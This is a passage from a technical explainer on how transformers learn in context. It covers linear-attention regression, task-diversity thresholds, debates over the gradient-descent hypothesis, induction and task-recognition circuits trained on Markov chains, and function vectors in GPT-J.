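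Whether this counts as suppression depends on the comparison. A plain gradient step of size 1 recovers the strong coefficient fully on average and only 1% of the weak one, so by comparison the trained matrix favours the weak feature. Exact regression would recover both coefficients from any two examples that aren't multiples of each other, since the labels contain no noise. The head can't do this because exact regression has to invert each prompt's own covariance, while A is the same for every prompt.

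The query-key product here weights features without selecting positions. As with the coloured shapes, the features that matter are inferred in the sum of y_i x_i, which contains all the information about w available to the head.

### Longer prompts and different inputs

Because A is fixed after pretraining, a longer test prompt can only remove the sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues show that the error falls roughly as 1/M + 1/N², where M is the number of examples in the test prompt and N is the number in each pretraining prompt. A model pretrained with ten examples per prompt therefore recovers only 83% of the first coefficient and 9% of the second, even from a test prompt with a million examples. The remaining squared error is about 0.036, or 3.6% of the label variance.

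A fixed matrix also causes errors when the input distribution changes. If the weak feature's variance rises from 0.01 to 1 at test time, its weight of 8.9 makes the model overestimate the coefficient almost ninefold. Zhang and colleagues call this change covariate shift and prove that training on prompts with many different covariance matrices doesn't fix the problem for a single linear layer. In their experiments, larger transformers with nonlinear components did better, especially after training on varied inputs. Such models may be able to adjust their feature weights to the prompt, which a fixed A can't do.

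Changes in the labels are less of a problem. The formula works for any w, including one much larger than those in training. When the labels are noisy or depend nonlinearly on the inputs, the prediction still approaches that of the best linear model if the pretraining and test prompts are both long.

### How many tasks pretraining needs

The proofs about A assume that pretraining never repeats a task. In practice, a model sees a limited number of tasks, and it could do well by exploiting what those particular tasks have in common. In *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, Letey (2025) explains a theory, developed with Yue Lu and other colleagues, of how many tasks are enough.

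The model is one layer of linear attention. Pretraining uses n prompts, each with ℓ examples in d dimensions, and draws the w for each prompt from a fixed set of k random tasks. The theory describes large d only when ℓ and k grow in proportion to d and n grows in proportion to d², because the layer has about d² weights to fit. In 100 dimensions, this means on the order of 100 examples per prompt, 100 tasks and 10,000 prompts.

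The researchers calculate the trained model's error on new tasks and its error on new prompts for the old tasks. The difference measures how much the model relies on having seen a task before. With many pretraining prompts, long contexts and no noise in the labels, it is

- 1 − k/d when k is less than d,
- 0 when k is greater than d.

Label noise increases the difference between the model's error on new tasks and its error on old ones when k is below d, but doesn't change the threshold at which the difference disappears. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, the error on new tasks is higher by 0.5, which is half the variance of the labels. With 100 tasks, the difference disappears.

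A geometrical argument gives the same formula for the noiseless case. Fifty random tasks span only 50 of the 100 dimensions. Pretraining doesn't require the matrix to handle the other 50, and a model with slight weight decay would leave its weights there at zero. On average, half of a new task's squared length lies in those dimensions, and the model misses that half. Below the threshold, then, the model has memorised the directions in which the pretraining tasks lie more than the individual tasks, and its query-key product ignores features that never affected a label in pretraining.

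Letey compares this with dMMSE, a predictor from Raventós and colleagues that does memorise. It assumes every prompt comes from one of the k pretraining tasks and uses the examples to decide which. This is the best strategy for those tasks, but its disadvantage on new tasks shrinks extremely slowly as k grows, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. In 100 dimensions, only about one random task in 20 million has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more with a given new task. One hundred tasks are enough to span the space, but a memoriser would need an enormous number to have one close to every new task.

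A transformer with softmax attention and MLP blocks also closed the gap far sooner than dMMSE would. But the threshold of k = d assumes that tasks point in random directions. Letey leaves more structured tasks to future work, and these are presumably closer to the tasks a language model handles in text. Task diversity also matters in models trained on Markov chains, though memorising and inferring take a different form there.

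Li, Bai and Huang (2025), in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, study the same question using a spin glass, a physics model of many magnets that influence one another with random strengths. Here, each entry of the merged query-key matrix acts as a magnet, and the training prompts determine the strengths. With ten input dimensions, training on 1,000 tasks brought the matrix close to the identity, while training on 10 did not. They attribute the difference to the energy landscape, which they say has one global minimum with many tasks and several local minima that trap training with few.

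The reported local minima are doubtful because the layer's output is linear in the merged matrix, so the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights and can't have separate minima. It could have a connected flat region of equally good solutions, but the weight decay in the paper's landscape calculation rules that out too. The paper's plot of the landscape reduces 121 dimensions to two, which may show minima that don't exist.

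Counting equations explains the result more simply. Only 110 of the 121 weights affect the output, and each prompt supplies one equation, so ten prompts leave at least 100 directions in weight space undetermined. Li, Bai and Huang report that the number of these flat directions falls as tasks are added. But each prompt in their set-up has its own task, so adding tasks also adds data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The theory Letey describes separates them by treating n and k as different quantities.

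### Regression and look-up need different attention

In regression, every label provides information about w, so the head should use all of them, whereas only matching examples help in Huang and colleagues' look-up task.

Linear attention can do badly at look-up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 random keys of length one in 64 dimensions, each with a label of +1 or −1, and the query repeats one of the keys. If linear attention uses the identity as its query-key product, the matching example contributes its label with a strength of 1. The other 999 each contribute a small random amount, and the sum of these has a standard deviation of √(999/64), or about 4, which is too large for the output to reveal the correct label reliably. Softmax attention with a large enough multiple of the same scores would put most of its weight on the match. Duranthon and colleagues proved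 that softmax attention has this advantage on a related task.

Practical versions of linear attention are more elaborate, but they still have to compress the context into a memory of fixed size. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares four of them (Gated Linear Attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention) with softmax attention in the same kind of transformer block. The softmax model learned a task that required copying from context, but a representative linear model didn't learn it reliably.

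Limited memory doesn't fully explain the gap. The linear models learned substantial associative recall (retrieving something from the context when given part of it) when the researchers trained them on it directly, but ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce it. Changing the training may therefore narrow the gap, even with the same architecture.

Softmax attention weights are positive and sum to one, so in regression, a head that passes on labels at their original size can only return a weighted average of them. Given the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, the correct answer for the query (1, −1) is 3, but no weighted average of 2 and −1 exceeds 2. Scaling up the head's output could produce 3 for this query, but it would also scale up the answers for every other query.

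Several heads can get around this by subtracting one average from another. Suppose one head multiplies the score x_i · x by 0.1 and another multiplies it by −0.1. For the query (1, −1), the first returns about 0.65 and the second about 0.35. Their difference, divided by 0.2, is 1.495, close to the 1.5 that one linear gradient step of size 1 gives. The two values nearly match because the small scores keep softmax in the range where it is nearly linear.

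*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that training produces weights suited to this kind of subtraction. When multi-head softmax models were trained on linear data from random weights, their query-key products became diagonal, and the output-value weights of the heads summed to zero. Together, the heads approximated a gradient step with a correction for bias. A step of gradient descent therefore doesn't strictly require linear attention, although von Oswald and colleagues found that softmax models matched their construction less closely than linear ones.

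The correspondence is also looser for classification. *In-context classification* (2026) extends the theory of linear attention to prompts whose labels are classes. A trained softmax attention block behaved somewhat like the theory's linear model, but its logits varied noticeably less from prompt to prompt. Longer contexts brought its logits closer to the correct ones. The softmax block made better predictions than the linear theory in some settings and worse ones in others, so the theory is at best a rough guide to softmax models.

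### Do language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise more broadly that a transformer trained to predict sequences learns to build a loss function from its prompt and to lower that loss by gradient descent while computing its output. Such a model would be a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs an optimisation procedure. They expect language models to use similar mechanisms, but acknowledge that their results on small linear models may explain only a limited part of a complex process. Dai and colleagues had made a related proposal in 2022, interpreting in-context learning in language models as implicit fine-tuning.

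Papers by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues and by Gilad Deutch and colleagues dispute that findings from small regression models carry over to pretrained language models. A basic objection is that the small models were trained only on regression prompts, with a loss that depended only on the answer to the query. This training directly rewards a regression algorithm, so it isn't surprising that the models learn one. Language models train on ordinary text, where lists of inputs and labels are a small part of what they must predict, and the theorems don't cover that case.

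We can test the hypothesis by reordering the examples. The sum Σ_i y_i x_i is the same in any order, so one gradient step on all the examples gives the same prediction however we shuffle them. But language models' few-shot answers can change with the order. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time would also depend on order. That is a different algorithm from the one in the construction, though, and anyone who proposes it as the explanation would have to show that it predicts the changes we observe.

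Labels raise a similar problem. In the worked example, reversing the signs of both labels changes the prediction from 0.5 to −0.5, because gradient descent learns whatever task the prompt's labels define. But according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that altering the labels in a prompt did not drastically impair in-context learning. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. A model that still answers correctly after the labels change must already know the task from pretraining, and the prompt only helps it recognise which task is meant.

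Evidence from similarity also needs a baseline. Researchers can fine-tune a language model on some examples, put the same examples in its prompt, and compare how the two procedures change its internal vectors. But using the same examples in the same network may produce similar changes for reasons unrelated to learning. An untrained network would be a useful control, because it has the same architecture but can't learn from its prompt. If the two changes are about as similar in the untrained network, their similarity in the trained model is weak evidence about how that model learns.

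The name "gradient descent" covers many linear estimates. A single step from zero is just an average of label-weighted inputs, which a statistician might call a correlation estimate, and a preconditioned step may use almost any matrix. The hypothesis is more distinctive for several layers, where it predicts that each layer reduces the errors left by the one before. But describing the deeper models already required GD++, with separately tuned numbers for each layer. The more such adjustments the hypothesis permits, the less a good fit supports it. Even for linear regression, researchers have not agreed on which algorithm full transformers with softmax attention use.

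The gradient-descent account is well established for one layer of linear attention trained on regression, and well supported for deeper linear models on the same kind of task. For language models, it suggests a possible mechanism in which MLP blocks compute useful features, early attention layers join each input with its label, and later layers add up the labelled features. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated parts of this mechanism in small models, including one with an MLP block that learned to fit sine waves.

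Patching could test whether a language model takes repeated steps of gradient descent. In the construction, the example tokens hold the remaining errors after each layer, such as the 1 and −0.5 that replace the labels 2 and −1. If a language model works this way, its residual stream should contain such errors, and they should shrink from layer to layer. Increasing one of them should shift the answer in proportion to how similar that example's features are to the query's.

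## Markov chains: when a small transformer copies statistics and when it recognises the task

A linear attention layer pretrained on too few regression tasks does badly on new tasks, because its query-key product ignores directions that never mattered in pretraining. When the tasks are Markov chains, the number of tasks also helps determine which circuit forms. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A table of these probabilities, called the transition matrix, defines the chain.

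In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains and traced the circuits behind its predictions.

The training data come from K Markov chains, each with ten states, whose transition matrices are drawn at random and then kept fixed throughout training. Each training sequence is a 256-step run of one of these chains, and the transformer must predict the next state at every step. Each of its layers has one attention head and one MLP block. Generalisation is measured on sequences from newly drawn chains.

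A ten-state chain has 100 possible transitions, so a sequence of 256 steps contains each of them only two or three times on average. Estimates based on the sequence alone are therefore noisy. A model that has memorised the K chains can do better on the training data, because it only has to identify the chain and use the stored probabilities. With 128 chains, an ideal predictor of this kind is close to its best after about 100 steps, while counting transitions takes about 10,000 steps to do as well.

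### Four strategies

A model can generalise by estimating probabilities from the sequence or memorise by recognising a stored chain. In either case, it can use single states or pairs of neighbouring states as evidence. This gives four strategies, which we can tell apart with a small example.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains, X and Y. In X, A follows A 90% of the time, and in Y only 10%. In both, A follows B 30% of the time. Over a long run, X spends 75% of its time in A, and Y spends 25%. The sequence so far is B A A A B B A A.

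| Strategy | Evidence | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | How often each state has occurred | 0.60 |
| Generalise from pairs | What has followed the current state | 0.67 |
| Memorise, using single states | Which stored chain fits the state frequencies | 0.82 |
| Memorise, using pairs | Which stored chain fits the transitions | 0.87 |

The first two strategies add one to every count, to allow for short sequences. A has occurred five times in eight, so the first strategy gives 6/10. Of the four states that followed an A, three were A, so the second gives 4/6. The first memorising strategy uses only the counts. Five As and three Bs are nine times as likely under X as under Y, so X has a probability of 90%, and the prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The other memorising strategy uses the full sequence with its transitions, which is 27 times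 as likely under X, and this raises the prediction to 0.87.

If the sequence comes from X, the correct answer is 0.9, and memorising from pairs is the best of the four strategies. But on a new chain in which A follows A half the time, this strategy would swing between predictions near 0.9 and 0.1 as the evidence shifted, and never settle on 0.5.

Gibson and colleagues wrote down the ideal version of each of the four strategies for their ten-state chains. They then measured how far the transformer's predictions were from each ideal, testing half on training chains and half on new chains. They repeated the measurement at many points during a million training steps, for values of K from 8 to 1,024. The transformer almost always approximated one of the four strategies, and each strategy occupied a connected region on a plot of K against training time.

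This map comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, who described the choice as retrieval against inference, using either single states or pairs. Gibson and colleagues reproduced their four phases and looked for the circuits. The order in which the strategies appear depends on K:

| Number of training chains | Order of strategies |
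|---|---|
| Below K₁*, about 94 | Generalise from single states, memorise using single states, memorise using pairs |
| Between K₁* and K₂* | Generalise from single states, generalise from pairs, memorise using pairs |
| Above K₂*, about 7,000 | Generalise from single states, generalise from pairs |

The four phases also appeared in most of the architecture and data variations the researchers tried. A one-layer model never learned either pair-based strategy, because both require one attention layer to combine neighbouring states and another to collect the result across the sequence.

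### An induction head that counts

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph with 23 connections, such as the one from the first MLP block to the keys of the second attention head. They cut one connection at a time by replacing the values it carried with their average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered most, cut all the others at once, then tried adding and removing single connections. In their example models, removing any connection from the final circuit made the predictions worse, and adding one hardly improved them.

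Counting single states needs only the first layer. Its attention head attends to all positions about equally, which gives the frequency of each state, and the MLP block turns these frequencies into a prediction that does not depend on the current state.

Generalising from pairs uses an induction head. In text, the head often has one match to copy, but in a Markov chain the current state has usually occurred many times, so the head spreads its attention over the states that followed those occurrences and averages them. In the sequence B A A A B B A A, the states that followed an A are A, A, B and A. With a quarter of the weight on each, the head's output represents 75% A and 25% B. Edelman and colleagues (2024) called this a statistical induction head.

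The circuit in the trained model differs slightly from the one that Elhage and colleagues found in attention-only models, where the second head compares the current token with the previous-token head's output. In the trained model, the first MLP block has already combined each state with its predecessor into one vector, and the second head takes its queries, keys and values from these vectors. Gibson and colleagues regard the two circuits as functionally equivalent. The query-key product still selects positions by matching, but it matches features that the MLP block computed.

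### A circuit that averages and then decodes

When the model memorises using pairs, the first head again reads the preceding state, but the second head no longer looks for matches. It attends almost uniformly to the whole sequence. The circuit works in three stages:

1. The first attention head and the first MLP block encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).
2. The second attention head pools these vectors into their average, φ = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).
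3. The second MLP block decodes the average, together with the current state, into probabilities for the next state.

Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector and the circuit a task recognition head. The task is to predict sequences from one particular chain.

The encoding of each pair of states has to be nonlinear. Suppose one chain tends to stay in the same state, so its pairs are mostly AA and BB, and another tends to alternate, so its pairs are mostly AB and BA. If the encoding just adds a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, AA and BB have the same average as AB and BA, because both sets contain one A and one B in each position. The model then can't distinguish the chains. An encoding that gives 1 when the two states are the same and 0 when they differ would separate them. Attention heads only form weighted sums of their values, so with uniform attention the nonlinearity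 must come from the MLP block.

The strongest evidence that φ identifies the chain comes from patching. The researchers ran the model on a sequence from one chain, saved the output of the second attention head, and inserted it into a run on a sequence from another chain. The model still used the current state of the second sequence, but predicted the next state as if the first chain had produced that sequence. In the two-state example, when a sequence from Y has reached state A, the model should give A a probability of about 0.1 for the next state. Inserting the task vector from an X sequence should raise this to about 0.9, although the Y sequence is unchanged.

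Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information φ contains about which chain produced the sequence. During training, the estimate rose towards its maximum, which is log₂ of the number of equally likely chains, or 5 bits for 32 chains. They calculated it indirectly, from the vectors that the first MLP block gives to each possible pair, and treated the pairs in a sequence as independent draws, although neighbouring pairs share a state. They also left out the model with 64 chains, whose estimate fell late in training, probably because of the estimation method.

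A further test used linear decoders to check whether φ represents the frequencies of the pairs or the probability of each stored chain. Provided K was not too large for the model's width, the decoders recovered the chain's identity better than expected from a vector designed to represent frequencies, but they did not recover the frequencies unusually well. The average so seems to be specialised for telling the training chains apart.

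The simple three-stage circuit comes from a model trained on 32 chains. When models trained on 64 or 128 chains were restricted to this circuit, they did not perform well, and adding connections improved performance only gradually. Patching the task vector still worked in both cases. With more chains, the circuit therefore seems to keep its general design but gain dependencies that the three-stage description omits.

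The model infers from the prompt which of its stored tables applies, which is close to selection in the most demanding sense. Yet the second head's query-key product contributes almost nothing to this inference, because it gives every position roughly the same weight. The first head selects the preceding position for every chain. The MLP blocks determine what distinguishes the chains and which probabilities to retrieve. Someone who looked only for sharp attention patterns would find the induction head but miss this circuit.

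### Two numbers for the induction head

After the model has learned to count single states, its loss stays flat for a while and then drops sharply as the induction head forms. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues built a simpler network for the case where K is infinite and no chain ever recurs.

The network has no MLP blocks, each head writes into its own part of the residual stream, and each head can learn a bias towards particular distances. The final prediction is a weighted average of four distributions:

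- the last state, repeated (weight w_A)
- the states that the first head reads (w_B)
- the states that the second head reads (w_C)
- what the first head wrote at the positions that the second head reads (w_D)

The ten states are interchangeable on average, so each block of a query-key product reduces to a single number, by a symmetry argument like the one Muşat and colleagues used for lists of pairs. When the network trained from zero, only two attention parameters grew: δ, the extra score that the first head gives to the preceding position, and β, which sets how strongly the second head responds when the first head's output at a position contains the current state.

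At position i, the first head gives the preceding position a weight of

e^δ / (e^δ + i − 1).

At position 100 this is 1% when δ is 0, 60% when δ is 5 and over 99% when δ is 10. Once δ is large, the second head gives a score of β to every position that follows an occurrence of the current state, and zero to the rest. If one position in ten is a match, the matches together get weight e^β / (e^β + 9), which is 10% when β is 0, 45% when β is 2 and 94% when β is 5. When δ and β are both large and all the final weight is on w_C, the network predicts exactly the proportions in which states have followed the current one.

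### Why training moves towards induction

At the start, β and δ are zero, so both heads average over the whole sequence. Training quickly removes the weight on repeating the last state, which leaves w_B, w_C and w_D at about one third each. At this stage the network counts single states.

If one replaces every sum over the sequence with its expected value, the loss near this point depends only on the product βδ. Neither number could then start to grow while the other was zero. Making both negative would also lower the loss as much as making both positive, so this calculation doesn't explain why training always finds the induction head. The missing part comes from two small correlations that remain in sequences of finite length. To first order, the loss is

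L = L₀ − c_β β − c_δ δ,

where L₀ is the loss from counting single states and both coefficients are positive.

The bias in δ arises because a chain is slightly more likely than average to be in the same state two steps later. For randomly drawn chains with ten states, the probability is about 10.8% rather than 10%. The excess comes entirely from states that repeat. A state follows itself with a probability that averages 1/10, but the square of this probability averages 2/110, which is more than 1/100, because some states are much more likely to repeat than others. Reading the preceding state therefore helps a little with predicting the next one, even without an induction head. Summed over the ten states, the excess is F = 9/110, or about 0.08, and the coefficient is

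c_δ ≈ w_B F / N,

where N is the length of the sequence. The gain comes through w_B, the path on which the first head's reading goes straight to the prediction. This path has no role in the finished induction head, so a shortcut that later disappears helps to build the first part of the circuit.

For β, suppose that B often follows A and that the current state is A. The untrained first head averages everything up to each position. At a B, this average includes the A that came just before, so A is slightly overrepresented there compared with other positions. If the second head gives more weight to positions where A is overrepresented, it will read more Bs, and B is a good prediction. The effect at position i is proportional to 1/i, because the first head divides its attention among i states. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/N gives the harmonic number H_N, which is close to ln N + 0.58.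 The result is

c_β ≈ w_C I H_N / N,

where I measures how far the probabilities after each state differ from the overall frequencies. It is positive unless the current state gives no information about the next one. (A further term in c_β has no proven sign, but it was negligible in numerical calculations.)

With w_B and w_C at one third, gradient descent gives

dβ/dt ≈ I H_N / (3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N).

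Both numbers grow at constant rates while the loss barely changes. If the ten states were equally common, the value of I would also be about 0.08, so for sequences of 1,024 steps β would grow about 7.5 times as fast as δ. When the numbers approach one, the exponentials in softmax dominate and the loss falls steeply.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the correlation behind c_δ but leaves the rest of the sequence unchanged. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, while δ grew in proportion to time squared because it now depended on β. In the list-of-pairs model, the previous-token head depends on β in the same way from the beginning.

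### How long the induction head takes to form

If the network predicts only the state after the end of each sequence, the induction head should form after a time proportional to N/log N, because β grows faster and at a rate proportional to H_N/N. Doubling the sequence from 512 to 1,024 steps should multiply that time by about 1.8. If the network learns to predict at every position, as language models do, the time is proportional to 2N/(log N)², and the same doubling multiplies it by about 1.6.

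In the list-of-pairs task, the time grew with the square of the number of pairs, mostly because only one item in a list matches the query. In a Markov chain, about one position in ten follows an occurrence of the current state, however long the sequence is, and the small contributions from these positions add up.

The simplified network confirmed the N/log N law, and so did a two-layer transformer without its first MLP block. Gibson and colleagues then restored learned embeddings, separate query, key and value matrices, and a final MLP, and varied the training method. With plain gradient descent and learned distance biases, the laws still held. They failed in two other cases:

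- With AdamW, a variant of Adam, and learned distance biases, the time hardly depended on N when the network predicted at every position. A factor such as (log N)²/N shrinks all the relevant gradients alike, so the optimiser's rescaling cancels it.
- With AdamW and rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, the predicted scaling failed as well. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to the encodings, because the network has to build its preference for the preceding position out of many rotations at different frequencies, which the theory does not describe. Their comparison does not include rotary encodings with plain gradient descent.

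The size of the starting weights also matters. With large starting weights, δ grew quadratically whether or not the researchers removed its bias, and with small ones, neither number followed the simple laws.

Gibson and colleagues mapped the four phases in a transformer that used both AdamW and rotary encodings, so the theory doesn't predict how long that transformer takes to form an induction head, though it does explain how weak correlations can start one. Most recent language models also combine rotary encodings with a similar optimiser, so there is little reason to apply the N/log N law to them.

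### A race between circuits

Whether the induction head forms depends on K, and near K₁* it can also vary between training runs. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains, starting each model from different random weights. Each model either formed an induction head fairly early or didn't form one within 50,000 steps.

They explain this as a race between the induction head and the circuit that memorises using single states. Suppose the prediction is a mixture of the two,

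π = ϑ π_a + (1 − ϑ) π_b,

where π_a and π_b are the probabilities that the circuits give to the correct next state. Gradient descent raises ϑ when π_a is larger than π_b, so the mixture shifts towards the circuit that is currently better. The gradient that reaches each circuit is also proportional to its share. When ϑ reaches 0.9, circuit b learns at only a tenth of the rate it would have if it had the prediction to itself. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have made better predictions.

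A transformer takes longer to memorise the chains as their number, K, grows, but it takes about the same time to learn an induction head for any K. It therefore learns the memorising circuit first only when K is small.

Two interventions support this account. In the first, the researchers divided the gradient on the first head's attention to the preceding state by ten, without changing what the model computes on any input, and allowed ten times as many training steps. This slows learning of the induction head but not of the competing mechanism. K₁* roughly doubled, meaning that the model needed about twice as many chains before induction prevailed. In the second, they gave the second MLP block the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, which speeds up memorisation, and K₁* rose about tenfold.

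The first experiment isolates the effect of speed better than the second. If K₁* depended only on how many chains the network has room to store, slowing one circuit would not move it. The second experiment changes more than speed, because a model given the chain doesn't have to infer it from noisy evidence, so its memorising circuit can also become more accurate. The tenfold shift may therefore overstate the effect of speed alone.

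Nguyen and Reddy proposed the idea of a race before this paper, in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, where the circuits that memorise and those that generalise in a small transformer are largely independent. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse a model with a gate that chooses between a prediction from the weights and one from the context. They use this model to explain why in-context learning can emerge in training and later fade.

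The same thing happens between K₁* and K₂*. The induction head forms first, but the circuit that memorises using pairs can reach a lower loss on the training chains and eventually replaces it. The model then gets better at predicting training sequences and worse at predicting new ones. Examining the model only when the loss first levels off would therefore reveal an induction head that the model later stops using.

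### How many chains the model can memorise

Above K₂*, the model should keep its induction head indefinitely. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that hasn't memorised its chains after a million steps might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues instead measured how long after the induction head formed models began to do better on the training chains than counting pairs allows. Apart from an offset in the fit, this time grew roughly as 1/(K₂* − K)², and the best fit put K₂* at about 7,000. By that formula, raising K from 5,000 to 6,000 quadruples the time.

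A second estimate of K₂* uses the fraction of chains that a model memorises. Beyond about 256 chains, models memorised only some of them, and the fraction would reach zero at about 5,000 if it kept falling in a straight line. Both estimates are extrapolations, so they support only a rough value of several thousand.

A lack of capacity probably sets this limit. To find out which part of the network lacks it, the researchers built a minimal version that receives neighbouring pairs directly, encodes them with one MLP block, averages the results into a task vector and decodes that vector with another MLP block. Making the encoder deeper hardly changed how many chains the network could usefully memorise, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder reduced the number about tenfold. Widening the task vector increased the number roughly exponentially until the vector had about 100 dimensions, one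 for each possible transition. The network therefore recognises a chain relatively easily but has difficulty storing and retrieving its probabilities.

This also means that K₁* and K₂* have different causes. The regression threshold that Letey describes, where the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions, comes from calculating the best solution, not from which solution training reaches first. Earlier studies disagreed about whether speed or capacity governs the change from memorising to generalising. Gibson and colleagues suggest this was partly because the studies examined different thresholds.

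Averaging and decoding can also work without memorised chains, which complicates the contrast between the two circuits. With a wide enough task vector and enough different chains, the minimal network learned to store the frequencies of all 100 transitions in the average and read off the relevant ones. It then generalised to new chains as well as an induction head does, without any matching. The full transformer did the same when the researchers forced its second head to attend uniformly and gave it about 100 dimensions instead of 64.

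A model can predict like an ideal pair counter without containing an induction head. An induction head selects only the roughly 10% of positions that matter for the current state, so its output needs only ten numbers. The averaging circuit instead keeps all 100 frequencies, and the decoder selects the relevant ones. Selecting with the query-key product saves space, which may be why the narrower transformer relies on it.

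### Inferring which position matters

In all of these chains, the next state depends on the state just before it, and the model can learn this fixed rule during training. Language is less regular, and several groups have studied tasks in which the model must also infer from the prompt which earlier tokens matter.

Researchers can vary the task by changing the order of the chain, the number of preceding states that affect the next one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads for chains of any fixed order. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2026) lets the relevant number of states change within a sequence. The model then has to learn both the structure and the probabilities from the prompt, and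 single-layer transformers failed at this.

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how attention can make such an inference. Each prompt in their task contains ten short example sequences and a final one to predict. Every token after the first depends on one earlier token, its parent, which may be any number of places back. The parent positions are the same in every sequence in a prompt but change from prompt to prompt. The transition probabilities stay the same throughout training.

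Suppose there are two possible tokens, and each token copies its parent with probability 0.8. In three example sequences, the third token equals the first every time but equals the second only once. If the first token is the parent, the probability of this evidence is 0.8³ = 0.512. If the second token is the parent, it is 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032. With no other candidates, the probability that the first token is the parent is 0.512/0.544, or 94%.

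Wei and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this calculation with its attention scores:

1. Each head in the first layer retrieves, for every position, the token at the same position in one of the examples.
2. The second head compares two positions by adding up, over the examples, the logarithm of the probability that the token at one would follow the token at the other.
3. Softmax exponentiates these sums and normalises them, which gives the probability that each earlier position is the parent.
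4. The head reads the token at each position in proportion to this probability, and the output-value map turns it into a prediction.

In the example, the two scores are ln 0.512 and ln 0.032, and softmax gives weights of 0.94 and 0.06. Softmax suits this calculation because its exponential turns a sum of logarithms back into a product of probabilities.

Trained models came close to this construction. The second head's attention matched the true parents, and its query-key product consisted mainly of similar blocks along the diagonal, one for each working head in the first layer. In one model, about three of the ten heads did nothing useful. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the resemblance suggests that training finds similar ones.

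The query-key product does much more of the inference here than in the averaging circuit. Its weights are still fixed, and they store what the model learned in training about which token follows which. But the vectors it compares contain tokens from all the examples, which the first layer had to collect, so the second layer's score adds up evidence about which position matters in this prompt.

### Inferring the task from a few examples

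In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) use three tasks, each a different random assignment of labels to the same 64 kinds of item. The prompt shows four items with their labels under one of the tasks, then a new item. An induction head can't label the new item because the prompt never pairs that item with its label, so the model has to recognise the task.

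A transformer with two attention layers and a final MLP learned this in three steps. At first, both layers attended mainly to the query. The model ignored the examples and in effect guessed among the three tasks, with an accuracy of 30 to 40%. Accuracy rose to about 75% when the first layer attended to the labels in the prompt but not to their items. It reached 100% when the first layer joined each item with its label and the second layer read these pairs.

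The middle step works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, one that labels the query 5 and one that labels it 8, and no label occurs twice in a prompt. If 8 already appears among the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be 5. The model can infer this without tracking which item had the label 8. Minegishi and colleagues connect this with Min and colleagues' finding that altering the labels often reduces language models' performance only slightly, since shuffling the labels would not affect a circuit that uses only the set of labels. This explanation is possible, but a toy model with three tasks can't show that it is correct for language models.

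Like the task recognition head, the final circuit collects item-label pairs from the whole prompt, and an MLP block then computes the answer. But this network has no MLP block between its attention layers, and a plain average of added vectors would not preserve which item had which label. Uneven attention weights presumably preserve the pairing, so selection may partly serve the same function as the first MLP block in Gibson and colleagues' network.

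When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads, different heads developed different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose smoothly. However, the measures of each head's attention still changed abruptly. A smooth learning curve in a larger model therefore does not rule out circuits forming suddenly inside it.

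## Which heads carry few-shot tasks in pretrained language models

In Gibson and colleagues' small transformer, moving one vector from one run to another changed which Markov chain the model used to predict. Researchers had already found vectors with a similar effect in pretrained language models. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced them to a few attention heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson described them independently in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023).

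### Extracting a vector for antonyms

Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", so the correct next word is "late". Todd and colleagues extract the vector for this task as follows:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. The prompts use different words, so the contribution of any particular word mostly averages out.
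2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, early:", so that they no longer show a consistent task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of "late" rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

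Todd and colleagues kept the same ten heads for every task, out of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They tested each vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The prompts had either shuffled examples or no examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

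| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
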